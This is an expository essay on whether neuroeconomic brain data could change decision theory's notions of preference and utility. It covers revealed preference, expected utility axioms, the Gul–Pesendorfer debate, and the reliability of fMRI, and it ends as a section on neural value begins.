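# How neuroeconomics could force revisions to the notions of preference and utility in decision theory

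## What preference and utility mean in standard theory

Decision theory studies how agents choose among options and how they ought to choose if they are rational. Its two central notions are preference, which is a ranking of options, and utility, which is a number assigned to each option so that higher-ranked options get higher numbers. Neuroeconomics is a younger field that took shape around 2000, when, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, neuroscientists who studied decisions turned to the formal models of economics and some behavioural economists turned to the brain for evidence. Neuroeconomists record neural activity while people or animals choose. *The Emerging Standard Neurobiological Model of Decision Making* (Wu and Glimcher 2018) describes a hypothesis that some of them have drawn from such recordings, that consistent choosers behave as they do because their neurons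 encode the value of each option as a firing rate and the brain picks the option with the highest rate.

If that is right, something very like utility is a physical quantity that a scientist could measure without observing any choices. Economists spent much of the twentieth century building a theory that did not need such a quantity. Whether brain measurements should change the theory depends a good deal on how it works without one.

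### Preference as a ranking

A preference relation compares options two at a time. A ≽ B means that a chooser considers A at least as good as B. She strictly prefers A if A ≽ B but not B ≽ A, and she is indifferent if A ≽ B and B ≽ A. Theorists usually also require the relation to be complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options, A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. Transitivity means that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

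The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) illustrates it with a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for any swap she regards as an improvement. She walks into a shop with A and pays the dealer to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has the stamp she came in with and is thirty cents poorer.

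For a finite set of options, a utility function exists if and only if preferences are complete and transitive. This is a function u such that u(A) ≥ u(B) if and only if A ≽ B. Such a function is ordinal, which means it represents only the ranking of the options, so 1, 2, 3 serves as well as 1, 2, 900. Averages of ordinal utilities are therefore meaningless, which matters for any treatment of risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with two gambles. An even chance of outcomes with utilities 2 and 4 averages 3, which beats an even chance of 0 and 5, at 2.5. Relabeling the 5 as 10 leaves the ranking of the four outcomes unchanged, but the second gamble now averages 5 and comes out ahead.

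### From pleasure to choice

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism in the late eighteenth century, understood utility in terms of pleasure and pain. The first neoclassical economists adopted the concept in the 1870s, treating utility as an amount of satisfaction. Edgeworth (1881), in *Mathematical Psychics*, imagined a "hedonimeter", an ideal instrument, never built, that would register a person's pleasure from moment to moment. Colander (2007), in *Edgeworth's Hedonimeter and the Quest to Measure Utility*, reports that Edgeworth thought utility was directly measurable. Vilfredo Pareto argued that without a way to measure amounts of pleasure, economists should consider only the order in which people rank things, and by the 1930s John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen had rebuilt the theory of demand on order alone. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed "dropping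 off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" by defining preference through choice. Hands (2007), in *Economics, Psychology, and the History of Consumer Choice Theory*, traces this move away from psychology and observes that brain scanners may now make something like Edgeworth's instrument possible.

In Samuelson's revealed preference approach, someone who chooses X when she could have had Y reveals a preference for X over Y. The weak axiom of revealed preference rules out direct reversals. If she picks X from one menu that contains Y, she must not pick Y over X from another.

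Adding a third option can lead a visitor to a friend's house to violate the axiom. On his first visit he can stay for tea or go home, and he stays. On the next, the friend offers tea or cocaine, and he goes home even though tea is still available. His reversal doesn't seem irrational, since he learned something about his friend from the offer of cocaine. A theorist can preserve the axiom by describing the options more finely, so that "tea with a friend" and "tea with a friend who keeps cocaine" count as different options. But if any reversal can be redescribed this way after the fact, no choice could ever violate the axiom.

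Satisfying the weak axiom is also not enough to show that someone has a ranking. Suppose a shopper, offered two fruits at a time, takes an apple over a banana, a banana over a cherry, and a cherry over an apple. No choice directly reverses another, but the three form a cycle. *Revealed Preference and Order Representation* (Da Silva and Bonini, 2026) distinguishes this problem from a second one, which is that a finite set of choices that fits one ranking may also fit others.

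Economists disagree about whether a preference is a mental state or only a pattern in choices. *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory* (Hands 2014) describes revealed preference as a broad programme with several versions, some sharply different from others. On the behaviourist reading, a preference is just a pattern in choices, and completeness holds automatically because a person facing a menu has to do something. Mentalists take a preference to be a state of mind that helps to explain the choice, so a person may have no view about some pairs of options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most economists never fully accepted Samuelson's approach, and the more common interpretation of preference is now an ordinal ranking with some psychological content.

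### How gambles give utility a scale

Choices among gambles yield more than a ranking of outcomes. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions on preferences over lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. They kept completeness and transitivity and added continuity, which says that if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is some probability at which the chooser is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble between A and C. They also relied on the independence axiom, which says that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the chooser prefers.

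These axioms yield a utility scale. Suppose a chooser ranks three holidays, with Cardiff best, Bangkok in the middle and Amsterdam worst. We set u(Cardiff) = 1 and u(Amsterdam) = 0, then offer her either Bangkok for certain or a gamble that gives Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam with probability 1 − p. She takes the gamble when p is close to 1 and Bangkok when p is close to 0, so by continuity there is a value of p at which she is indifferent. If that value is 3/4, the gamble's expected utility is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4, so u(Bangkok) = 3/4. In general, the utility of the middle option is the p that makes her indifferent between that option and the gamble.

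Independence extends the scale from single outcomes to every lottery. Consider an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam. The chooser is indifferent between Bangkok and her 3/4 gamble, so by independence she can put the gamble in Bangkok's place without moving the lottery up or down her ranking. What is left is a lottery over Cardiff and Amsterdam only, in which Cardiff has a chance of 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. Any lottery over the three holidays boils down in this way to a single chance of the best outcome, and that chance equals the sum

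EU(L) = Σ p(x) · u(x),

where p(x) is the probability of outcome x. She prefers whichever lottery has the larger sum. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a chooser who satisfies the axioms always has such a function, and that anyone who has one satisfies the axioms. (Many people break independence in experiments, which is a matter for a later section.)

The endpoints 0 and 1 were arbitrary. If the scale had run from 1 to 5, Bangkok's utility would be 4, still three quarters of the way up. This kind of utility is cardinal in the same way as temperature in Celsius. The zero and the size of the unit are conventions, but comparisons between differences don't depend on them.

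### What the scale leaves out

The value u(Bangkok) = 3/4 came from a choice about risk, so it reflects the chooser's attitude to taking chances as well as her liking for Bangkok, and the method cannot separate the two. It therefore does not show that Bangkok would give her three quarters of the satisfaction of Cardiff. Two people who would get the same enjoyment as each other from each of the three holidays could still settle on different values of p because one of them hates to gamble. Leonard Savage, who extended the theory to cases without known probabilities, warned in 1954 against confusing the new function with "the now almost obsolete notion of utility in riskless situations"; *Expected utility* (2002) quotes the warning alongside Kenneth Arrow's verdict that cardinal utility under certainty was meaningless.

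The confusion is easy to make because an older theory did treat utility as something that helps produce choices. Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that a gambler weights the utility of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results and takes the gamble with the highest total. Moscati (2023), in *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*, insists on distinguishing Bernoulli's theory from von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Bernoulli derived choices from utilities, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern derived a utility function from preferences over lotteries, and that function plays no part in producing the decision. For the same person, one of the two functions can flatten out as wealth grows while the other steepens.

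We also can't compare utilities between people from their choices alone. Two travellers might both be indifferent between Bangkok and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, even if the three holidays range from misery to bliss for one traveller and from dull to slightly less dull for the other. Their choices would be identical, and so would their utility functions once we set the endpoints at 0 and 1. To say that Cardiff is worth more to the first traveller than to the second, we need a further assumption.

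All this fits the standard defence of expected utility as an as-if model. Milton Friedman and Savage wrote in 1948 that people "behave as if they calculated and compared expected utility", and added that the theory's validity did not depend on whether psychologists could find any sign of the calculation. On this view, the theory should be judged by the choices it predicts. Behavioural economists have often objected. Colin Camerer and George Loewenstein held that the ultimate test of a theory is how accurately it identifies the actual causes of behaviour. Moscati replies that the objectors' own models do no better on this test. Prospect theory, for example, in which people value gains and losses from a reference point and distort the probabilities, involves calculations that Moscati thinks are too demanding for anyone to carry out, even unconsciously. The disagreement matters for neuroeconomics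 because someone who accepts the as-if defence can grant every finding about neurons and still see no reason to change the model.

### Choices that vary, and choices that depend on others

So far the chooser has always given the same answer to the same question. Real people do not. Strzalecki (2025), in *Stochastic Choice Theory*, reports that they reverse a substantial fraction of their choices when they face the same options again, whether days or minutes later. Random utility models accommodate the reversals by letting each option's utility vary:

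U(A) = V(A) + ε(A),

where V(A) is a fixed part and ε(A) a random part drawn afresh at each choice. The chooser takes the option whose total is highest on that occasion. In the most widely used version, the logit model, two options with equal fixed parts each win half the time, and an advantage of one unit in V raises the better option's share to about 73 per cent.

Random utility models can be tested. Every draw of the random terms gives a ranking, and no ranking can satisfy more than two of the three conditions that A is above B, B is above C and C is above A. The probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A therefore cannot add up to more than 2. Someone who made each of those choices 80 per cent of the time, for a total of 2.4, would refute every random utility model. Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter generalised this constraint into an axiom, and *Revealed Stochastic Preference*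 (2018) gives a one-paragraph proof that, for finitely many options, choice probabilities fit some random utility model if and only if they satisfy the axiom. Wu and Glimcher point out that the random utility model is the closest of all the economists' models to neural data, since firing rates also fluctuate from one trial to the next.

Game theory applies the utility scale to situations in which the outcome depends on what several people do. The payoffs in a game are utilities, so they include everything the players care about. If a player would rather split $20 evenly with a stranger than keep it all, the even split has the higher payoff for her, even though it leaves her with less money. Each player also has beliefs about what the others will do, and picks a strategy that maximises her expected utility given those beliefs.

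An equilibrium also requires the players' beliefs to be correct. Consider a penalty kick in which the kicker wants to shoot away from where the goalkeeper dives, and both sides are equally good. If the goalkeeper expects the ball to go left more often than right, she dives left, and a kicker who foresees this shoots right. The players are in equilibrium, with neither able to gain by changing, only when both choose each side with equal probability and each expects this of the other. Individual rationality does not guarantee this, because each player could respond perfectly to a mistaken belief. A neural finding could therefore bear on a game through what the players want or through what they expect of each other.

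### What the instruments measure

Neuroscientists have two main ways to observe a brain as it makes a choice. In single-neuron recording, a fine electrode picks up the electrical pulses (action potentials) of individual cells, timed to the millisecond. The method is invasive, so most of the data come from monkeys and rodents, with some from patients who have electrodes in place for medical reasons. Each experiment samples a tiny share of the cells in a region. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) can be used on healthy people and covers the whole brain, but it tracks activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen that lag several seconds behind, and each point in the image combines the activity of many thousands of neurons.

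With both methods, researchers look for activity that rises and falls with how much the subject wants an option, as judged from her choices. They call this signal subjective value. Wu and Glimcher list several regions where researchers find it, among them the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies above the eyes, and the striatum, deeper in the brain. They avoid calling it utility because a firing rate, which runs from zero to about a thousand pulses per second, has a true zero and a fixed unit, whereas the theorist chooses the zero and unit of von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale. Researchers can instead look for a neural signal that plots as a straight line against utilities derived from choice.

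A correlation of this sort doesn't show whether the signal helps produce the choice. Valuable options also attract attention and prompt the subject to prepare to move, and either could activate the same neurons. Researchers can use stimulation and lesions to test whether the signal matters. If passing a current through a group of cells shifts choices towards the option those cells respond to, their activity very probably contributes to the decision. Damage to a region, from a stroke or from surgery in an animal, shows whether normal choice depends on it, although the damage is rarely precise and may also impair memory or perception.

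### Four things a revision could change

Talk of revising decision theory can refer to four separate proposals, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

The mildest revision would change what economists accept as evidence. A researcher might use brain recordings to estimate someone's utility function, or to decide between two models that predict the same choices, without changing either model. Researchers disagree about whether such data can count as evidence at all.

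A deeper revision would change the formal axioms, for example by giving up transitivity or independence, or by letting an option's value depend on the rest of the menu. Choice experiments can also motivate such changes. Prospect theory came from them alone, decades before brain-imaging studies of gambling, so a neural argument for a new axiom has to add something that behaviour had not already shown.

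A revision could also keep every axiom and change what "preference" and "utility" mean. If "utility" referred to a quantity in the orbitofrontal cortex, a person could have a utility for something she will never get to choose, and she could choose against her own utility by mistake. Neither claim makes sense under Samuelson's definition.

Moscati stresses in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility* that expected utility theory both describes how people choose and sets a norm for how they rationally ought to choose, and that it could fail as a description but survive as a norm. A person may agree that a lottery ticket is a bad buy and still buy it. Philosophers have mostly kept expected utility as a norm through some forty years of rival models built to fit behaviour better, so a neural recording that only explains why people break the axioms gives them no new reason to drop it.

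## Whether brain data can count for or against a theory of choice

The as-if defence of expected utility permits economists to ignore the brain. In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, the Princeton economic theorists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer went further, arguing that economists have no reason to consider the brain when they judge a model. The essay, which circulated from 2005 and appeared in a handbook in 2008, was a response to Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec, who had called for an economics built on evidence from the brain. Gul and Pesendorfer accepted that economists could borrow ideas from psychology, but they objected to using brain data to reject standard models. They also objected to measuring welfare by a person's "true utility" instead of her choices (discussed in a later section).

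Their argument about evidence has three premises:

1. Standard economic models are about choices. They contain no assumptions about the brain and imply nothing about it.
2. So no finding about the brain can contradict one of these models.
3. A new theory drawn from brain data either predicts different choices or it doesn't. If it does, economists can test it on choices alone. If it doesn't, it adds nothing to economics.

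If all three are true, brain data may inspire a theory but can never count for or against one.

Gul and Pesendorfer illustrated the first two premises in the slides for a talk, *The Idea of Neuroeconomics*. Camerer and his co-authors had traced much risk-averse behaviour to fear, and fear to the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain. A finance textbook defines a risk-averse person as one whose von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function is concave, which means that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Gul and Pesendorfer asked which statement is more true and answered that it depends on the discipline. Someone with no amygdala and no fear who turned down every fair bet would still be risk-averse in the textbook's sense.

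A 2006 post on the economics site Econlib accepts that findings about one subject can't refute a theory about an unrelated one. A study of cats, for example, can't disprove a theorem about prime numbers. But this principle rules out using neuroscience to test economics only if the two fields are just as unrelated.

### Whether economic models are only about choices

If a preference is just a pattern in choices, as behaviourists hold, the first premise is true by definition. Camerer, in *The case for mindful economics*, complains that this makes the argument uninteresting, because nobody can debate a definition. Harrison and Ross (2010), in *The Methodologies of Neuroeconomics*, more charitably read Gul and Pesendorfer as making the sociological claim that most economists want to know how incentives and opportunities affect choices, and that the answers don't depend on what goes on in anyone's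 head. But Harrison and Ross note that Gul and Pesendorfer allow interest rates into their models, although an interest rate also summarises a process, the expected future dealings of many people. Gul and Pesendorfer exclude only the processes inside the skull, and Harrison and Ross call excluding these as a general principle "a mere prejudice".

The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List reject the premise for a different reason. They think preferences and beliefs are real in the way that electrons are. Physicists can't see electrons, but they accept that electrons exist because their best theories use them to explain what instruments register. Economists' best theories likewise explain what people do by what they want and believe. A choice is evidence for a preference, not the preference itself, just as a track in a cloud chamber is evidence for a particle. Other sciences of behaviour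 went through the same argument decades ago. Noam Chomsky, for example, observed that children learning to talk hardly ever make certain grammatical mistakes that trial and error would produce, which is hard to explain without supposing that something in the child's mind rules them out.

Game theory gives economists their own reason to take this view. A goalkeeper who dives left may expect the ball to go left, or she may prefer diving that way. A game theorist explains the same dive by her beliefs in the first case and by her payoffs in the second.

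Dietrich and List are equally opposed to replacing preferences with descriptions of neurons. Two people can both prefer tea to coffee even if their brains produce the preference in different ways, much as two computers with different chips can run the same program. A theory written entirely in terms of neurons would miss the preference they share. On this view, brain recordings are evidence about a state of mind, as are choices, survey answers and response times. A behaviourist can still reject this view and treat preferences as a convenient summary of choices. She loses no prediction about demand by doing so, but she can't claim to have explained the choices.

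Schipper (2009), in *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?*, argues that economists already rely on more than choices. Suppose a black box picks x from {x, y}. Gul and Pesendorfer define welfare by choice, so they have to conclude that the box is better off with x. If someone then opened the box and found a machine, most economists would withdraw that conclusion even though the choice hadn't changed, so they must have been assuming that the chooser was human. To show this assumption, Schipper takes the opening of an earlier paper by Gul and Pesendorfer on temptation and replaces each reference to a person with "machine", so that it describes a machine that craves a hamburger at lunchtime and visits a vegetarian restaurant to protect itself.

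No finite list of choices could reveal whether the chooser is human, because a programmer can copy the list into a table and have a machine read from it. Schipper also proves that, for any consistent list of axioms, no general procedure can determine for every possible machine whether its choices satisfy them. The proof uses a machine that first runs another program and makes well-behaved choices only if that program stops. To know whether this machine satisfies the axioms, we would need to know whether the other program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine this for every program.

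The theorem supports Schipper's case less than the black box does. It applies even to procedures that read the machine's entire program, so looking inside would not help either. The difficulty also comes from machines that never answer, whereas an economist can easily check the axioms for someone who answers every question about a finite set of options. The black box does show that economists use non-choice information to decide whose choices matter for welfare, but it does not show that such information could favour one theory of choice over another.

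### What it would take to contradict an axiom

The second premise is nearly right. Bernheim (2008), an economist who hopes that neuroeconomics will succeed, explains why most clearly in *On the Potential of Neuroeconomics*. He considers the hypothesis that people always choose the option that produces the most activity in certain brain regions. This hypothesis is compatible with any choices, even though it sounds like direct confirmation that people maximise utility.

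Suppose a shopper's neurons fire 30 times a second for an apple and 20 for a banana when only those two are on offer, and she takes the apple. When the shop adds cherries, the rates change to 15 for the apple, 25 for the banana and 10 for the cherries, and she takes the banana. Both times she chose the fruit with the highest rate, yet she has broken the weak axiom of revealed preference. Another shopper works down a fixed checklist. She keeps only the fruit under a pound, then only the fruit in season, and so on until one is left, skipping any test that none of the remaining fruit passes. Nothing in her brain need correspond to a fruit's value, but Bernheim cites a proof by Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti that people who choose by checklist satisfy the weak axiom.

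To derive the axiom from firing rates, we also need to know that adding an option never changes the neural ranking of the others. A researcher could check this by recording from the shopper's brain as she chooses from different menus. But if she always takes the fruit with the highest firing rate, any change in the ranking that matters will show up in her choices, so the researcher could observe those without recording from her brain.

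Bernheim still thinks that a neural finding could, in principle, refute an axiom. If none of the neural mechanisms that would produce choices satisfying the axiom is compatible with what neuroscientists have found, the axiom is false, and an economist could learn this without seeing anyone choose. Neural evidence could also support an axiom. If the brain's wiring guaranteed that each option has a fixed value, and that the other options on offer only rescale these values without reordering them, the weak axiom would follow for every menu, even untested ones. So the second premise is false as a matter of logic, but it was largely right in practice when Bernheim wrote. A test requires a great deal of knowledge about which mechanisms produce which choices, and neuroscientists could then describe the mechanism only for very simple tasks.

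Researchers have often skipped this step. In 2004 Samuel McClure and colleagues reported that some brain regions responded mainly to immediate rewards, while others responded to rewards at any delay. Some readers took this as evidence for a model in which people give extra weight to the present and so reverse their plans as a reward draws near. Bernheim compares this inference to guessing what a computer program does from how the programmer divided the code. A program could evaluate immediate and delayed rewards in separate subroutines and never reverse a plan, while another could use the same code for both and reverse its plans constantly.

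### When choices leave theories tied

Economists often have to decide between theories without having observed the choices that would separate them. This is a problem for the third premise, even though any two theories either predict the same choices or they don't.

In *Economic Insights from "Neuroeconomic" Data*, Caplin and Dean (2008) treat Gul and Pesendorfer's argument as a "litmus test" that any use of unusual data has to pass, and offer an example they think passes. In their model, a shopper with fixed preferences looks at the options one at a time, stops at some point, and takes the best she has seen. No ordinary choice data could refute this model. If she takes an apple over a banana on Monday and the banana over the apple on Tuesday, she may have stopped looking on Tuesday before she saw the apple.

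Caplin and Dean's remedy is to record how a subject's choice develops. She sees a set of lotteries on a screen and highlights the best one she has found so far, changing the highlight as often as she likes. She knows that the experimenter will record the highlighted lottery at a random moment, so she has an incentive to keep the highlight up to date. If she moves it from lottery B to lottery A, she has seen both and prefers A. If on another occasion she moves it from A to B, the model is wrong. The same data can help to explain why people give different answers to the same question. A random utility model attributes the reversals to changes in preferences, while the search model attributes them to changes in the order of search. H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak pointed out in 1960 that ordinary choices can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

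Gul and Pesendorfer could reply that highlighting a lottery, with money at stake, is itself a choice. That seems fair, but it makes the boundary between choice data and other data look rather arbitrary. They could also point out, correctly, that the two explanations predict different choices in some situations. If we point out the apple, a shopper who overlooked it will take it, and a shopper whose tastes have changed won't. But an economist who has only sales records can't point out the apple, and she could learn what would have happened from evidence about where the shopper looked.

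Finance has a similar problem on a larger scale. Economist Noah Smith's Noahpinion blog post *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015) starts from the standard formula for the price of an asset, p = E[mx], where x is what the asset will pay, m reflects how much investors will value money at that point, and E is the average over the futures they expect. Stock returns are slightly predictable over the long run. Some economists explain this by changes in investors' aversion to risk, which affect m, and others by irrational expectations about x. Prices alone can't show which explanation is right, because m and x appear in the formula only as a product, but a direct measure of what investors expect might. Smith adds that if survey answers turned out to predict prices, anyone who ran the surveys could make money from them, so the answers would be hard to dismiss as uninformative.

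Camerer complains that theorists produce models faster than anyone can test them. For example, most people would rather bet on drawing red from an urn with 50 red balls and 50 black than from an urn with an unknown mixture, even when they can choose the winning colour. This ambiguity aversion, which Daniel Ellsberg made famous, conflicts with standard expected utility. By Camerer's count, about a dozen theories explain it. If two of them fit the choices equally well, he would take more seriously the one that also fits the brain data. That would save economists from working out what every theory implies for contracts, asset prices and so on.

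Camerer also uses his main example to answer Gul and Pesendorfer's claim that their opponents could not point to a single case in which brain imaging revealed a parameter of choice. The example is an experiment he published with Ming Hsu and three others in 2005. The team estimated each healthy subject's ambiguity aversion from choices for money and used fMRI to measure activity in the right orbitofrontal cortex. Subjects who were less averse to ambiguity had less activity there. The researchers extrapolated this relationship to zero activity, the level they assumed for patients with damage to that region, and predicted a parameter of 0.85. The estimate from such patients' actual choices was 0.82.

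The experiment does refute the claim that there was no such case. The team still needed choice data to calibrate the scanner and check the prediction, so Gul and Pesendorfer could treat the experiment as an example of their third premise, in which a theory inspired by the brain makes a new prediction and choices confirm it. But the scans gave information about what these patients would do that the choices of healthy people did not. The match between 0.85 and 0.82 is harder to assess, because Camerer gives neither number a margin of error and the prediction extrapolates beyond the subjects used to fit the line. The experiment also doesn't change the standing of the dozen theories of ambiguity aversion.

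Camerer also objects to Gul and Pesendorfer's claim that economists can describe mistakes in terms of preferences, beliefs and constraints. On their account, an American in London who steps into the road after looking the wrong way has a subjective constraint: the strategy of crossing only when no car is coming is not available to her. Camerer finds this strained, since nothing prevents her from turning her head. Psychologists would compare her mistake to the Stroop task, in which people have to name the colour of the ink a word is printed in but tend to say the word instead. In both cases, people give the automatic response unless they make an effort to override it. Practice improves performance on the task, and fatigue or distraction worsens it, so Camerer predicts that the American will be in more danger if she is on the phone. An economist could model this as a constraint that tightens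 during phone calls, but would have to learn about the effect from psychologists.

### What the mechanism adds

Bernheim's middle position is easiest to see in his notation. Suppose an economist wants to know how a sales tax affects what people buy. Let y be a person's purchases, let x be the things economists usually measure, such as taxes, prices, income and age, and let w be everything they don't measure, including features of her brain. Then

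y = f(x, w).

The economist treats w as noise and estimates how y tends to change with x. A neuroeconomist wants to see inside f. She studies neural activity, z, which depends on the person's circumstances, and the way in which that activity leads to a choice:

z = Z(x, w)
y = Y(z, x, w).

Putting the first equation into the second gives f(x, w) = Y(Z(x, w), x, w).

An economist who has good data on x and y, and cares only about the effect of x on y, doesn't need Z and Y. If two accounts of the brain imply the same f, the difference between them doesn't matter to her. If they imply different f's, she can use data on purchases to find out which is right. Knowledge of the mechanism might still suggest which form of f to look for. For example, a study of how advertising captures attention, and how attention leads to purchases, might suggest what shape to expect for the effect of advertising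 on sales, though she would no longer need to consider attention once she knew the shape.

An economist also gains little from being able to predict choices (y) from brain activity (z). Bernheim imagines a graduate student who announces that he can forecast very accurately which grocery customers will buy milk, using only whether they reach out and take a carton. Brain activity during a decision is an earlier step in the same process. It can predict the purchase very well without providing any information about how a tax on milk would affect purchases.

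The mechanism becomes useful when the data on x and y are bad, as they often are. A common problem is that something in w affects both x and y. For example, economists want to know how much an American workplace pension plan, the 401(k), increases saving. Suppose patient workers save 12 per cent of their pay with a plan and 10 per cent without one, while impatient workers save 4 per cent with a plan and 2 per cent without. The plan adds two percentage points for everybody. But patient people look for jobs that offer plans, so suppose that three quarters of the workers with plans are patient, against one quarter of the workers without. The average saving rates are then 10 per cent and 4 per cent, and the plan appears to add six points. If neuroscientists found a stable trait of the brain that marked people as patient, an economist could compare equally patient workers with and without plans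 and recover the true figure. Bernheim calls such a trait a "patience marker". It belongs to w and exists before the decision, unlike the act of reaching for the milk.

A similar marker for altruism might show how much people's charitable giving influences their friends. Friends tend to both resemble and influence each other, so their donations alone can't separate the two effects. If my friend's inborn generosity predicts my donations after controlling for my own generosity, influence is the more likely explanation. Neither marker existed when Bernheim wrote. He thought that even if they did, people might refuse to have their brains or genes surveyed.

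Camerer hopes for more than this. Until the 1970s, he recalls, economists treated the firm as a black box that turned labour and capital into output, and they learned a great deal by opening it and studying the contracts inside. He expects similar gains from looking inside the individual. Bernheim doubts the comparison. He argues that economists looked inside the firm because people trade with one another there, and trade is what economists study, but no trade takes place inside a person's head. Economists could have studied the engineering of production a century ago, but they have never shown much interest in it. He also suggests that the brain is more like a Russian doll than a box, and asks whether good economics will eventually require string theory.

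### Predicting choices when nobody is choosing

The most ambitious item on Bernheim's list is using brain activity to infer choices that people never made. Economists want to know what a person would pick from every possible menu at a given moment, but they see her pick from only one. To infer the rest, they usually assume that her preferences stay the same from one occasion to the next, or that other people share them. They could ask her what she would choose, but answers to hypothetical questions are often inaccurate. Her brain's response to each option might be a better guide, if it is stably related to what she would really choose.

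Bernheim describes an early experiment by Jezewski and colleagues that tested whether neural responses recorded when people are not choosing can predict their later choices. The researchers recorded subjects' responses as they looked at items they did not expect to choose among, then surprised them with real choices. The responses predicted what the subjects picked, though only for small sets of simple items. In *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences without Choices* (2014), Alec Smith, Bernheim, Camerer and Antonio Rangel developed the method further. They fitted a statistical model relating choices to brain responses recorded when no choice was on offer, then used it to predict choices that were not used in the fitting, some involving new items and others new groups of people. The predictions were accurate enough for the team to conclude that the approach is feasible, which is a weaker claim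 than that it is ready to replace market data.

Unlike in the milk carton case, nobody is buying anything here, so the brain activity isn't a step on the way to a purchase. This result is also the hardest to reconcile with a ban on non-choice data, because the method would be most useful where no choices exist, as with a product that has not yet gone on sale. But the revealed preference theorist can keep her concepts, since Smith and his co-authors are predicting choices. They trust the predictions because other choices have confirmed them. An economist could use the results in a standard demand curve without changing her definition of preference.

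### How far to trust the scans

Glenn Harrison, an experimental economist, thinks the methods of neuroeconomics are a bigger problem than its logic. In *Neuroeconomics* (2008), he dismisses much of the field's early publicity as "academic marketing hype" and says that what remains is "still all potential". Smith disagreed with Gul and Pesendorfer in principle, but in 2015 he wrote on Noahpinion that he couldn't think of much that neuroscience had contributed to economics.

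One of Harrison's complaints is that an fMRI result depends on a long chain of estimates, and researchers often treat the output of one step as exact when they use it in the next. He calls this "MacGyver econometrics", after the television hero who improvises his equipment. Harrison and Ross give an example from work that they otherwise admire. Paul Glimcher, Joseph Kable and Kenway Louie used people's choices to estimate how quickly money lost value for each person as it was delayed, and then looked for brain activity that followed the estimated values. Each estimate had a margin of error, but the team ignored these margins when comparing the values with the scans, which makes a correlation look more certain than it is.

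Harrison and Ross also worry that the blood flow fMRI detects may not reflect neural activity. Yevgeniy Sirotin and Aniruddha Das measured the two separately in monkeys and found that blood flow sometimes increased in anticipation of an event that never came, without a matching increase in neural activity. This complicates decision experiments, in which people anticipate rewards most of the time.

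In 2020 the Neuroimaging Analysis Replication and Prediction Study showed how much fMRI findings can depend on the analyst. It gave 70 teams the same fMRI data from 108 people who had decided whether to accept gambles, and asked each team nine yes-or-no questions about whether activity in a particular brain region was related to a particular feature of the task, such as the size of a possible loss. No two teams analysed the data in the same way. On one question 84 per cent of teams reported a significant effect, and on three others only about 6 per cent did. On the remaining five, between 21 and 37 per cent did, so a reader who had seen only one team's paper could easily have got the minority answer.

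The teams disagreed partly about where to set the threshold for significance. Many produced similar brain maps before applying one, and the organisers found considerable agreement when they pooled the maps. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* examines how to pool such results, using maps from 55 of the teams. Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, argue that some of the variation in studies of this kind comes from three avoidable pitfalls, so it may overstate how much careful analysts would differ. But Germani, Fromont and colleagues (2025), in *HCP Multi-Pipeline*, still describe the root causes of the variation as an open question. To help others find them, they have released the results of 24 typical methods of analysis applied to scans of 1,080 people.

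For the uses that Camerer and Bernheim have in mind, it also matters whether the same person gives the same result twice. In 2020 Maxwell Elliott and colleagues pooled 90 experiments that had measured this for fMRI tasks. The average reliability was about 0.4, on a scale where 1 means that differences between people are perfectly repeatable and 0 means that they are all noise. A task with a low score can still produce a robust group average. For example, if a region responds to losses to about the same degree in nearly everybody, the average will be reliable even though the measured differences between individuals are mostly error. A low score therefore doesn't count against the claim that a region responds to losses, but it is a serious objection to a patience marker, which has to tell one person from another. It is also a reason for caution about Hsu's experiment, which began from differences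 between healthy subjects. Philip Kragel and colleagues replied in 2021 that fMRI can be highly reliable if researchers measure the right thing, particularly if they combine signals from across the brain instead of averaging over a single region.

Even a reliable signal needs interpreting. Researchers often see activity in a region and infer that the subject was afraid, or tempted, because earlier studies linked that region to fear or temptation. The strength of this reverse inference depends on what else activates the region. Suppose it is active in 90 per cent of tasks that frighten people and in 60 per cent of tasks that don't. If we initially thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the subject was afraid, seeing the activity should raise our estimate only to 60 per cent. Harrison and Ross note that Glimcher raised this kind of objection to McClure's study of immediate and delayed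 rewards, since two of its supposedly emotional regions also respond in tasks that require calm calculation. They quote Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who co-created prospect theory, admitting that he finds one reverse inference attractive, believes it and forgets to qualify it: that people enjoy punishing those who treat them unfairly. Harrison and Ross think the problem is less severe for the branch of neuroeconomics that looks for a common currency of value in the brain, because that work began with recordings from single cells in rats and monkeys.

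## Whether utility is a quantity the brain computes

Neuroeconomists who look for a common currency of value start from the theorem that consistent choosers behave as if they maximised a utility function. Paul Glimcher and others take the theorem literally. Wu and Glimcher set out the thesis that utilities exist as firing rates, and that people choose as they do because the brain selects the option with the highest rate.

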